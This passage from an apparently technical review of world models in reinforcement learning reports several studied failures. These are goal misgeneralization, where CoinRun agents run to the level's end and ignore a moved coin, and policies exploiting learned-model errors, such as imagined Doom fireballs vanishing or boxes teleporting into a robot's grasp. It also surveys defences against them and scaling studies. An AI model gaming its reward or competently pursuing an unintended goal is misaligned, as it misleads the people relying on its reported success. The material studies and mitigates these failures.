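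Lambert and colleagues also adjusted the last layer of one cart-and-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the planner's reward without lowering the model's likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a planner can perform badly with a high-likelihood model, but because they searched for this model deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model fitted to the current policy's data is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

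*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an example in which the best-fitting model always leads to the wrong choice. Option A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and option B earns it with probability 0.3. Each outcome also has ten irrelevant yes-or-no details, and each detail is "yes" with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The model must use one probability for all eleven parts of an option's outcome. The best fit is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for B. An agent that chooses using this model always picks B and earns 0.5 less on average than it would with A. Fitting only the reward leads to the right choice, which is the argument for value-equivalent models. A model with a separate probability for each part would also lead to the right choice.

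Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured which prediction errors matter to a planner. From each starting state, they ran 300 action sequences in the simulator and compared the outcomes with the model's predictions. They separated the error common to all 300 predictions from the errors in the predicted differences between outcomes. The common error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the errors in the differences improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the common error, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the common error worked better on two tasks, so this isn't a general rule.

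The same data can separate faulty predictions from a faulty goal cost, the latent distance that these planners minimize. Min and colleagues replaced LeWorldModel's predictions with encodings of the real outcomes, then measured how well the cost ranked the action sequences. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the rank correlation with the true error rose from 0.46 to 0.98, so the predictions were at fault. On Push-T it rose from 0.19 to 0.63. On the cube task it stayed near zero, as it did for four other kinds of model, so perfect predictions would not have made that cost useful. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) similarly attributes failures on distant goals in the two-room task to the planner's objective, not its dynamics.

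### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The robot with the faulty reward head is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

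Success rates can make this failure hard to notice. A trained agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and may have done slightly better only because it avoided hazards better.

Langosco and colleagues tested model-free agents, so the fault lay in the agents' policies and value functions, which favoured different goals. Estimated value was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place with the highest estimated value.

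More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. If few training levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, an agent with the wrong goal loses little average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore trains agents to minimize their largest expected shortfall from the best possible return. This made goal misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it.

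If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, "touched the coin" and "reached the end" predict reward equally well, so a world model's reward head could still learn either. Few studies have tested model-based agents for this. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to move the goal away from its training position for an agent with a learned reward head and then check whether the dynamics, reward or value predictions failed.

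The closest results concern other parts of the agent. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that never reached its goal in a 13×13 grid, even though its learned dynamics were nearly perfect. Every recorded episode ended at the goal, so the data contained no transitions starting there. As a result, the position decoded from the encoder's output for the goal state was 10.5 cells off. Letting the data-collecting agent walk through the goal raised success from 0% to 100%. The planner had failed because its goal was encoded wrongly, not because it was competently pursuing a different one.

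*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* comes closer, with agents that propose their own targets and sometimes pursue impossible ones. An estimator that learns to reject such targets reduces the problem, but it estimates whether the agent can reach a target, not whether the target earns the intended reward.

One direct test would be to train DreamerV3 on CoinRun with the coin always at the end, then move the coin and compare the reward head's predictions at the coin and at the end wall. Retraining the policy in imagination with the correct reward and fixed dynamics would show how much of the failure came from the reward head.

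## Observed cases of policies exploiting their models

A policy can also learn behaviour that earns reward only inside the model. According to the theory of model exploitation, this is hard to rule out whenever the model is imperfect, but the theory doesn't show that training will find such behaviour. Several groups have seen policies learn it, first in a video game and more recently with robots.

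### Doom without fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room in the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The training data was 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict a probability distribution over the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A small controller then trained entirely inside this model to survive as long as possible.

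In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts. It could also make a forming fireball vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that an agent in this position "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

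They addressed this by making the model more random. A temperature setting controls how much the sampled next states vary, and an exploit that depends on one precise prediction works less reliably when predictions vary. The table gives average scores for controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
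| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived to the end of almost every imagined episode but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature to 1.15 more than halved the imagined score and raised the real score more than fivefold. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less from it.

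The first row is a weak example of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they depended on how the agent moved.

### Imagined grasps

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The policy learned from scratch inside a 1.4-billion-parameter video model, which was initially trained on 16.5 hours of the robot's unstructured play. In one exploit, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the imagined box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The reward head scored only whether a frame looked like part of a successful demonstration,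 so it presumably did not penalize the box's unrealistic movement.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a similar case, in which the model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses. They attribute this to compounding error and to the policy's actions drifting away from the model's training data as the policy improves.

A world model can overestimate a policy's success even before the policy is optimized against it. *GroundedDream* (2026) compares the success rates of several versions of a robot policy in world models and in a simulator, from the same starting conditions. Two of the world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, so good and bad policies looked more alike. One likely cause is training data consisting mainly of successful demonstrations.

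In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training data more directly. They trained one video model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of a robot playing with objects by itself. On successful episodes, the models had nearly the same visual error (0.084 and 0.082). On missed grasps, the demonstration model had a higher error (0.080 against 0.066). Models trained on human data often predicted success where the real robot had failed.

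They then fine-tuned robot policies inside the models. In the demonstration model, training became unstable as policies exploited failures that the model had predicted as successes, and success on the real robot fell. Fine-tuning worked much better in the play model, which by then had been trained on 30 hours of data, but long fine-tuning could still raise a policy's score in the model while lowering its real success rate. Small errors in depth or contact can change whether a grasp holds or slips, so a policy that trains for long enough can learn grasps that hold in the model but slip on the real robot.

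Exploitation in the model is a warning sign, but it does not always lead to failure on the real robot. Yin and colleagues report that in several runs with the weaker models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but scored well in the model, yet it often still worked well on the robot. They suggest that these policies had also learned something useful, and that the situations in which the exploit works may never arise outside the model.

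They recommend keeping the policy close to its original version and stopping early based on real trials. Early stopping uses some of the robot time that a world model should save, since they ran 20 real trials for each policy version they evaluated.

Cases like these can't show how common exploitation is, because researchers describe the exploits they notice and rarely count the training runs without one. Janner and colleagues looked for exploitation in MBPO on a simulated hopping robot and found little sign of it.

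### Ensembles

The usual defences against overfitting don't prevent exploitation. Testing the model on held-out data shows how accurate it is on similar data, but the policy then moves to states where data are scarce. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) reports this in a simulated swimming robot. When the policy was trained with a single model, its predicted return rose by the end of each round of training while its real return fell.

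Their method, ME-TRPO, replaces the single model with an ensemble:

1. Several networks train on the same real data. They differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they receive the data.
2. At every step of an imagined rollout, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state. A trick that works in only one network therefore fails at most steps.
3. After every five policy updates, the agent estimates the policy's return in each network separately. Training continues as long as the policy has improved in more than 70% of them.
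4. When the share stays below that level, the agent collects new real data, retrains the networks and starts again.

ME-TRPO's performance improved as its ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on the half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant. It matched the model-free algorithms of the time with about a hundredth of the real data.

When Kurutach and colleagues used the average or median of the networks' predictions instead of choosing a network at random, the half-cheetah's performance declined late in training. An average is still a single model, with errors that the policy can exploit.

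The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation it requires. Training took about 10 hours for the swimmer and 110 hours for Ant on one graphics processor of the time. Most of that time was spent training the networks, which could have been done in parallel. An ensemble also can't protect against an error that all its members share.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

ME-TRPO can correct its model with new data, which an agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot collect. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) therefore penalizes such an agent for entering states where the model is unreliable.

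Their derivation starts from the gap between a policy's return in the model, Ĵ(π), and its true return, J(π). Let G(s,a) be the amount by which the model overrates the next state, measured by that state's true value. Writing G₀, G₁ and so on for successive steps of an imagined rollout, they prove that

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E( γG₀ + γ²G₁ + … )

An agent that subtracted γG from every reward would therefore compute the true return. It can't do this, because G depends on the true values, but it can subtract an upper bound instead. As in the simulation lemma, G is at most uRmax/(1 − γ) if the model misplaces at most a fraction u(s,a) of the probability. This gives the penalized reward

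r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a), with λ = γRmax/(1 − γ)

WOMBET's penalty has the same form and the same guarantee, that a policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its true return.

The theoretical penalty is extremely conservative. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99 Rmax, so an error of 1% cancels 99% of the largest possible reward. In practice, researchers choose λ by trial and error. Yu and colleagues also replace u, which nobody can measure, with the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an ensemble. The guarantee no longer holds after these changes.

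*MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization* compared MOPO with MBPO, which has no penalty, on 12 datasets from simulated robots. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the penalty raised the average score from 23.5 to 36.7 and helped on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was a Hopper dataset in which half of the data come from a fully trained policy. The table shows it alongside the two other datasets of this type.

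| Robot | Imitating the data | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| Hopper | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 |
| Walker | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 |

On Hopper, copying the recorded actions reached expert level, while MOPO scored 23.7. The unpenalized agent scored 56.0, but its results varied widely between runs, so the penalty may not have caused the whole drop. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often can't recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it.

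An agent trained with a penalty can still learn behaviour that is absent from its data. Yu and colleagues took data from a half-cheetah learning to run and relabelled them with a reward for jumping while running. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 2,971 and MOPO, which has one, scored 4,017. In a similar test, where Ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, MBPO scored 14 and MOPO 2,531. The penalty let the agent move beyond the data without exploiting the model's worst errors.

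Some of MOPO's advantage may have another source, since penalties of this kind also hide the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues identified.

The penalty is only as accurate as the uncertainty estimate. On the G1 task, Amigo and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread among a model's sampled predictions to its actual error. The ratio was 0.665 for the large video model but only 0.275 for a smaller recurrent model, which they call confidently wrong. A penalty based on the smaller model's spread would be far too small, and raising λ to compensate would also penalize states the model predicts well.

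MOReL is stricter than MOPO and ends the imagined rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy cross a few uncertain states on the way to familiar ones. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that any limit involves a tradeoff, because a strict one discards useful imagined experience and a loose one admits states that the model can't predict. Researchers still use uncertainty penalties for robots, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with the policy-learning algorithm PPO.

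### Discounting unreliable successes

A separate network can estimate how reliable a video model's predictions are. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network by replaying recorded actions in the world model and comparing the predicted frames with the real ones. Measures of visual features, depth, motion and image quality are combined into one score between 0 and 1, where higher means less reliable. The network learns to predict this score from the imagined frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It doesn't need the real future frames, so it can also score imagined rollouts that were never carried out in the real world.

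During policy training, the world model generates eight frames at a time. The score H for each segment then reduces its reward R:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3, a success with a reliability score of 0.5 keeps 85% of its reward, and a completely unreliable one keeps 70%. An imagined success therefore still receives more reward than a failure, which receives none. MOPO is harsher in this respect because it subtracts its penalty from the reward, which can make a doubtful success worth less than a failure.

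Chen and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with a policy trained on one demonstration per task. The table shows success rates after 200 training steps in the world model.

| Tasks | Before training | Without the discount | With the discount (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

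Without the discount, success on the Object tasks was 54.2% at 120 steps and later fell to 49.6%. One would expect exploitation to cause a decline like this, but this one is small enough to be due to chance. With the discount, success stayed at about 52%.

The best α depends on the tasks. On Goal, where errors built up more, α = 1 raised success to 66.2%. On the other two sets, α = 0.3 worked best. Chen and colleagues explain that too large a value discards experience that is still useful despite visual flaws.

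The network's scores also separated hallucinated from accurate segments with an AUROC of 0.94, measured against human judgements of 50 imagined segments. Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than guessing, so sharp images do not indicate that the predicted physics is right.

### Retraining on the exploit

Penalties leave the model's errors in place. Amigo and colleagues instead used the exploiting policies to find and correct them:

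1. They trained a policy in the model until it found a way to earn unrealistically high reward.
2. They ran that policy on the real G1 and recorded what happened. The real box did not jump into the hand, so the recording contradicted the model exactly where it was wrong.
3. They fine-tuned the original model on the play data and all the recordings so far, with a new reward head.
4. They trained a policy in the corrected model and looked for the next exploit.

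Seven rounds of corrections added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. Human operators also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to find other weak spots. In the imagined rollouts that Amigo and colleagues compare, the teleporting and the invisible force disappeared after the corrections. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real trials, but this result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

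WoVR follows a similar procedure but corrects the model once. Jiang and colleagues trained a video model on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, improved the policy in it, and then refined the model with 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy. Average success on LIBERO rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method, WMPO, reached 50.9% with the same number of real trajectories and a fixed model. WoVR also uses a different video model and starts some rollouts close to the critical moments of a task, so retraining explains only part of the difference. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes another system, World-VLA-Loop, that retrains its model on the updated policy's behaviour for the same reason.

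Someone has to run a policy on a real robot knowing that it will probably fail, which takes time and may be unsafe. Each round can correct only the exploits that the policy has found so far.

Stopping exploitation too early can leave the model's errors uncorrected. Kurutach and colleagues compared rules for ending each round of policy training. Using the policy's real performance was not the best rule, although it would seem to be the ideal check. They concluded that it was too cautious, because the agent explored less and the model learned less from the data.

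### Repair from human preferences

When new real data are too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to recognize an impossible prediction. RENEW, the method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose, uses such judgements to correct the dynamics model:

1. An ensemble of models estimates where predictions are uncertain, and the method picks starting states in proportion to their disagreement.
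2. For each chosen state and action, the model generates several possible next states.
3. A person picks the most realistic one.
4. Training makes the preferred outcome more likely than each of the others, and the cycle repeats with new estimates of uncertainty.

For single transitions, the model's probability of agreeing with the person is

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ is the probability it gives to the preferred outcome and p₂ the probability it gives to the other. Suppose a robot in a maze steps towards a wall. The model gives a probability of 0.2 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it. Its probability of agreeing with a person who picks the first outcome is then 25%, and training raises it.

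The person has to judge how realistic each result is, not how well it accomplishes the task. A robot that passes through the wall reaches its goal sooner, so judging by task success would reinforce the exploit.

In 10×10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from uniformly chosen states raised it only to 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, choosing states uniformly made the model worse than before, apparently because it overwrote predictions that were already correct.

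Each comparison carries little information. Training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match or beat ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions. The method is therefore more practical for repairing a model than for building one. It also looks for errors where the networks in the ensemble disagree, so it can miss errors they all share.

In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics made the choices instead of people, so the choices lacked the mistakes and disagreements of human judges. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty in small environments, so it remains to be tested whether a policy trained in a repaired model would exploit it less.

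## Scaling studies

Correcting a world model with new recordings or human judgements removes a few errors at a time. A larger model trained on far more data might avoid most of them. Scaling studies measure how much a model improves as researchers increase its size, data or computation, but only some test it outside the range of its training data.

### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. The most common form is a power law:

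L(C) = E + A · C^α

Here L is the error on held-out data, C is the training compute in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and α is negative. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large C becomes. With α = −0.15, ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the error above E. Other versions replace compute with the number of parameters or training examples. If the law holds, researchers can fit it to models trained with little compute and forecast the error of one trained with much more.

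Held-out data normally come from the same sources as the training data, so the same kinds of people or policies chose the actions in both. L can therefore fall steadily even if the model does not improve on actions that are rare in the data but that a planner may need.

### Robot models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) fit scaling laws to joint-embedding world models for robots. All their models use the same frozen image encoder, so only the predictor grows. The training data combine 23 datasets from 12 robot platforms, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. To measure error, they give the model an initial observation and the recorded actions, have it predict nine steps ahead, and compare its predictions with the encodings of the real images.

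The paper measures this error on DROID, a set of recordings of a real robot arm, and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. It calls both tests out-of-distribution because the scenes are new, but the training data include other recordings from DROID and RoboCasa, so they test new layouts and not new robots or physics.

Zholus and colleagues kept the lowest error that any model size achieved at each compute budget. They fitted four formulas to the results for models with up to 2 billion parameters, then checked the forecasts against results from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

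| Formula | Forecast error on DROID (thousandths) | Forecast error on RoboCasa (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken neural scaling law | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified neural scaling law | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The most accurate formula lets the exponent change with compute:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

On DROID, this formula gives an irreducible error of 0.218, while the ordinary power law gives 0.182. According to the fitted curve, the error of the largest training run is already within a few per cent of the higher estimate. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably require more data and greater variety in it, rather than more parameters alone. The irreducible error fell when they used sharper images and ten-step rather than two-step rollouts in the last phase of training.

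Models with lower prediction error generally planned better too. In RoboCasa, different abilities appeared at different amounts of training compute:

| Task | Compute at which models begin to succeed (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target pose | About 10²⁰ |
| Do the same while holding an object | About 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reach around an obstacle | About 10²¹ |
| Push an object towards a target | About 10²² |

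As in AnyGoal, contact with objects was harder than free movement. The results for the last two tasks come from models trained on ten-step rollouts. With two-step training, performance on the obstacle task was only weakly related to compute, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The pushing test is lenient, since any movement of the object towards the target counts as success. On a real robot arm, success rates tended to rise with model size.

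### One Atari game or 26

A larger model can be worse when data are scarce. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models on 100,000 transitions from each of 26 Atari games. A skilled policy collected the data, with random actions making up about 9% of the total and occurring most often at the start. For each game, Kim trained separate models with 2 to 96 layers (roughly 6 million to 300 million parameters) and measured their error on held-out data.

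| Effect of making the model larger | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 12 | Assault, Boxing |
| Error rises | 6 | Amidar, Ms. Pacman |
| Little change beyond a small size | 6 | Freeway, Seaquest |
| Error rises, then falls | 2 | Pong, Qbert |

In Pong, error fell as the model grew from 2 layers to 8, rose between 12 and 48, and was lowest at 96, a pattern known as double descent. A model just large enough to fit its training data exactly tends to fit the noise too, while a much larger model can fit the same data more smoothly. Kim suggests that games like Amidar are so complex that even the 96-layer model has not passed that size. But training error in Amidar was already close to zero with four layers, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

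Kim then trained models on all 26 games together. The three largest, with up to about 1.2 billion parameters, could fit the training data, and among these a larger model was never worse in any game. Kim attributes this to the variety of the games, which makes overfitting less likely. The joint models also had 26 times as much data, although a preliminary experiment with a fixed training budget suggests that the extra data doesn't fully explain the result. In the four games that Kim compared directly, however, a model trained on one game had a lower error than a joint model of the same size.

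Policies trained inside the best single-game models closed a median of 77% of the gap between random play and the policy that had collected the data. In three of four games, policies did significantly better when trained in the model whose size gave the lower prediction error. Kim did not train policies inside the joint model, so it is unknown whether its steadier scaling helps an agent play. Kim also did not test any model on a game missing from its training data.

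### Text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how text environments respond to an agent's commands. They varied the training data from 1,000 to 160,000 trajectories (single exchanges for StableToolBench). The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real response exactly, which understates accuracy in TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state.

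| Environment | Content | Accuracy levels off at | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | About 20,000 | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | Science experiments | About 20,000 | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | About 20,000 | 70.6% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | About 70,000 | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Responses of software tools | Not by 160,000 | 48.9% |

Models with 1.5 billion parameters were large enough for the first three environments, which follow fixed rules. In WebShop and StableToolBench, accuracy kept rising with model size.

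Li and colleagues also tested ALFWorld with changed layouts and new types of room. Agents succeeded about as often inside the world model as in the real environment, so the model had not just memorized its training rooms. However, the test favoured the model, which received a full description of the initial state, including the contents of closed cupboards. It didn't have to infer anything about the new layout and could apply the usual rules for opening, moving and picking things up.

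Nearly all the training data came from one agent, GPT-4o, and the model was less reliable for agents that behaved differently. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories with one trained on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents. They let other agents act inside each model, then replayed those actions in the real environment. The more varied data raised the success rate for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, from 6.2% to 10.3%, but lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.8% to 45.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse behaviour is crucial, but the average over the four agents missing from both datasets barely changed (33.3% and 33.7%).

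Joint training on several text environments, with 1,000 trajectories from each, generally improved accuracy, especially in TextWorld and WebShop, but not in StableToolBench. Sharing a model may have helped in text environments because they have a language and many everyday facts in common, and raised the error in Atari games because they have little in common.

### Many control tasks in one agent

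In 2023, Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang trained TD-MPC2 agents of different sizes, each on all 80 tasks in a set of simulated control tasks. Average scores rose with model size, up to 317 million parameters. Their later agent, Newt (2025), extends the approach to 200 tasks. It receives a text description of each task, learns from demonstrations, and then practises all the tasks together.

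These scores mainly measure how many tasks one agent can learn, because the agent trains on the tasks used to evaluate it. TD-MPC2's policy and value function also grow with its world model, so better scores don't show that the world model's predictions generalize further.

### Outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested extrapolation directly. They trained video models on simple simulated scenes in which a ball moves at constant speed, two balls collide, or a ball falls along a curve. Each model was given the first three frames and generated the rest. Software measured the balls' velocity in the generated video and compared it with their velocity in the simulator.

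For balls moving at constant speed, with sizes and speeds within the training range, a model with 22 million parameters and 30,000 training videos had an error of 0.022. With 310 million parameters and 3 million videos, the error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring software produces on perfect videos. For balls with sizes or speeds outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. Scaling did not consistently reduce this error. In a medium-sized model, it went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the number of videos rose from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million. A still larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

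More data of the same kind might not help, because it can fit more than one rule. Suppose every ball in the training videos moves at between 1 and 4 metres per second. The rules "the ball keeps its speed" and "the ball keeps its speed, up to a limit of 4 metres per second" both fit these videos perfectly. Adding parameters or more videos from the same range can't rule out the second rule.

Further experiments suggested that the models were imitating the nearest training example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could make a slow ball turn around with nothing in the scene to cause it. When all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, a red square could turn into a ball. In these tests, colour had the most influence on which training example a model matched, followed by size, speed and shape.

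Results were more encouraging for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used scenes with four objects drawn from eight types, which makes 70 possible combinations, and kept ten for testing. When they increased the training data from 6 combinations and 600,000 videos to 60 combinations and 6 million videos, the share of generated test videos that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%. Because the numbers of combinations and videos rose together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Even the smallest training set included every pair of object types, so the models always had some data on how any two types interact.

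### Later tests of video models

Kang and colleagues tested models that were small by current standards, were shown only one type of motion in the extrapolation tests, and did not take actions as input. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) added actions as an input in *ACWM-Phys*. They trained a separate video model in each of eight simulated environments, then changed one feature of that environment. The table gives the error in the moving parts of the image.

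| Environment | What changes | Error in familiar conditions | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stack cubes | Target position | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Push a rope | Length of the rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Move a cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Push sand | Amount of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pour water | Water level | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Seven-jointed arm | Larger workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 |
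| Two-jointed arm | Goal region | 5.6 | 8.9 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that models generalize well in simple tasks with clear geometry and badly in complex ones. The results for the two arms fit this conclusion. The rope results fit less well, because the error grew fivefold even though the pusher moves in only two dimensions. The comparison used only one model size, so it doesn't show whether scaling would reduce these gaps.

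Larger and more recent video models still have trouble with physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which current models struggled to extrapolate even simple mechanics. Video models may still contain the physical information they need. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) found that a simple linear function can read speed, direction, momentum and gravity from the internal activations of three open video models. But a model can represent an object's speed correctly and still use the wrong rule to predict what happens next.

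For *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 videos of real accidents and mistakes, such as a child stumbling, and cut each one at the moment when the outcome became unavoidable. Without guidance, video models tended to continue the scene as a routine action. Their continuations came closer to the real outcome when the prompt included a forecast of the accident that a separate AI system had inferred from the same opening frames. Even though these models were trained on very large and varied collections of video, they still seem to predict what usually happens next.

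### Agents that collect their own data

Most of these scaling studies used fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, an agent's data change as its behaviour improves, which could make scaling less regular. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a model-free agent in the Procgen game Starpilot and in the full version of Craftax, which has several dungeon levels.

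Average return was hard to forecast because it can jump when an agent discovers a well-rewarded skill. Zheng and colleagues therefore used chess-style Elo ratings. Two agents play the same set of reserved game instances, and the one with the higher return on an instance wins it. The best rating rose by roughly 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. At ten times the compute used to fit them, the forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times, they were about 80 Elo points too high, so an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from an exact forecast.

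The largest Craftax agent earned 54.0% of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it used 135 billion frames of experience instead of 4 billion. Since both games generate new layouts and the evaluation instances were held out from training, scaling agents without a world model improved their performance in new layouts.

In Craftax, a larger agent did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵, a reversal that isn't visible in the overall trend. At the middle budget, agents were learning to enter the dungeon and had stopped fighting enemies, although fighting still earned rewards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents didn't need extra capacity because they were replacing one skill with another, while the smaller agent could collect more experience with the same compute. Because this effect depends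 on how a particular game distributes its rewards, they argue that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments.

They did not test model-based agents. An agent like Dreamer also collects its own data, so its world model could face similar shifts. A smooth curve from a fixed dataset may therefore not predict how such an agent will scale.

### Wider coverage or better extrapolation

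Larger datasets usually contain more kinds of situations, so a test case is less likely to be new. To test whether scale also improves extrapolation, researchers have to enlarge the model and the dataset while keeping the range of situations fixed. When Kang and colleagues did this, error outside that range did not reliably fall. The best evidence therefore suggests that scale helps mainly by covering more situations.

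Training data can cover a test scene in this sense without containing that exact scene. The new combinations of falling objects and the new rooms in ALFWorld contained familiar parts that followed familiar rules. This fits Nam and colleagues' argument that a model can handle a new state if it has learned the local rules and each rule receives familiar inputs. A longer rope or a faster ball can give a rule inputs unlike those it was learned on, and there is little sign that size alone solves that problem.

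The controlled evidence comes from models with fewer than 500 million parameters and very narrow training data. A model trained on many kinds of motion might be more likely to learn a general rule, for example because no single speed limit would fit them all. One could test this by removing a range of speeds or object weights from a dataset like RoboJEPA's, training models of up to 8 billion parameters on the rest, and measuring error only on the removed range.

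## Trials of large pretrained world models on robots and in text environments

Most of the comparisons so far used small networks that learned one simulated environment. Researchers have also pretrained large world models on broad data and tested them on real robots, in Minecraft and in text environments where language models act as agents. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that one such model can combine data from many tasks and then give agents simulated practice where real trials are slow or risky.

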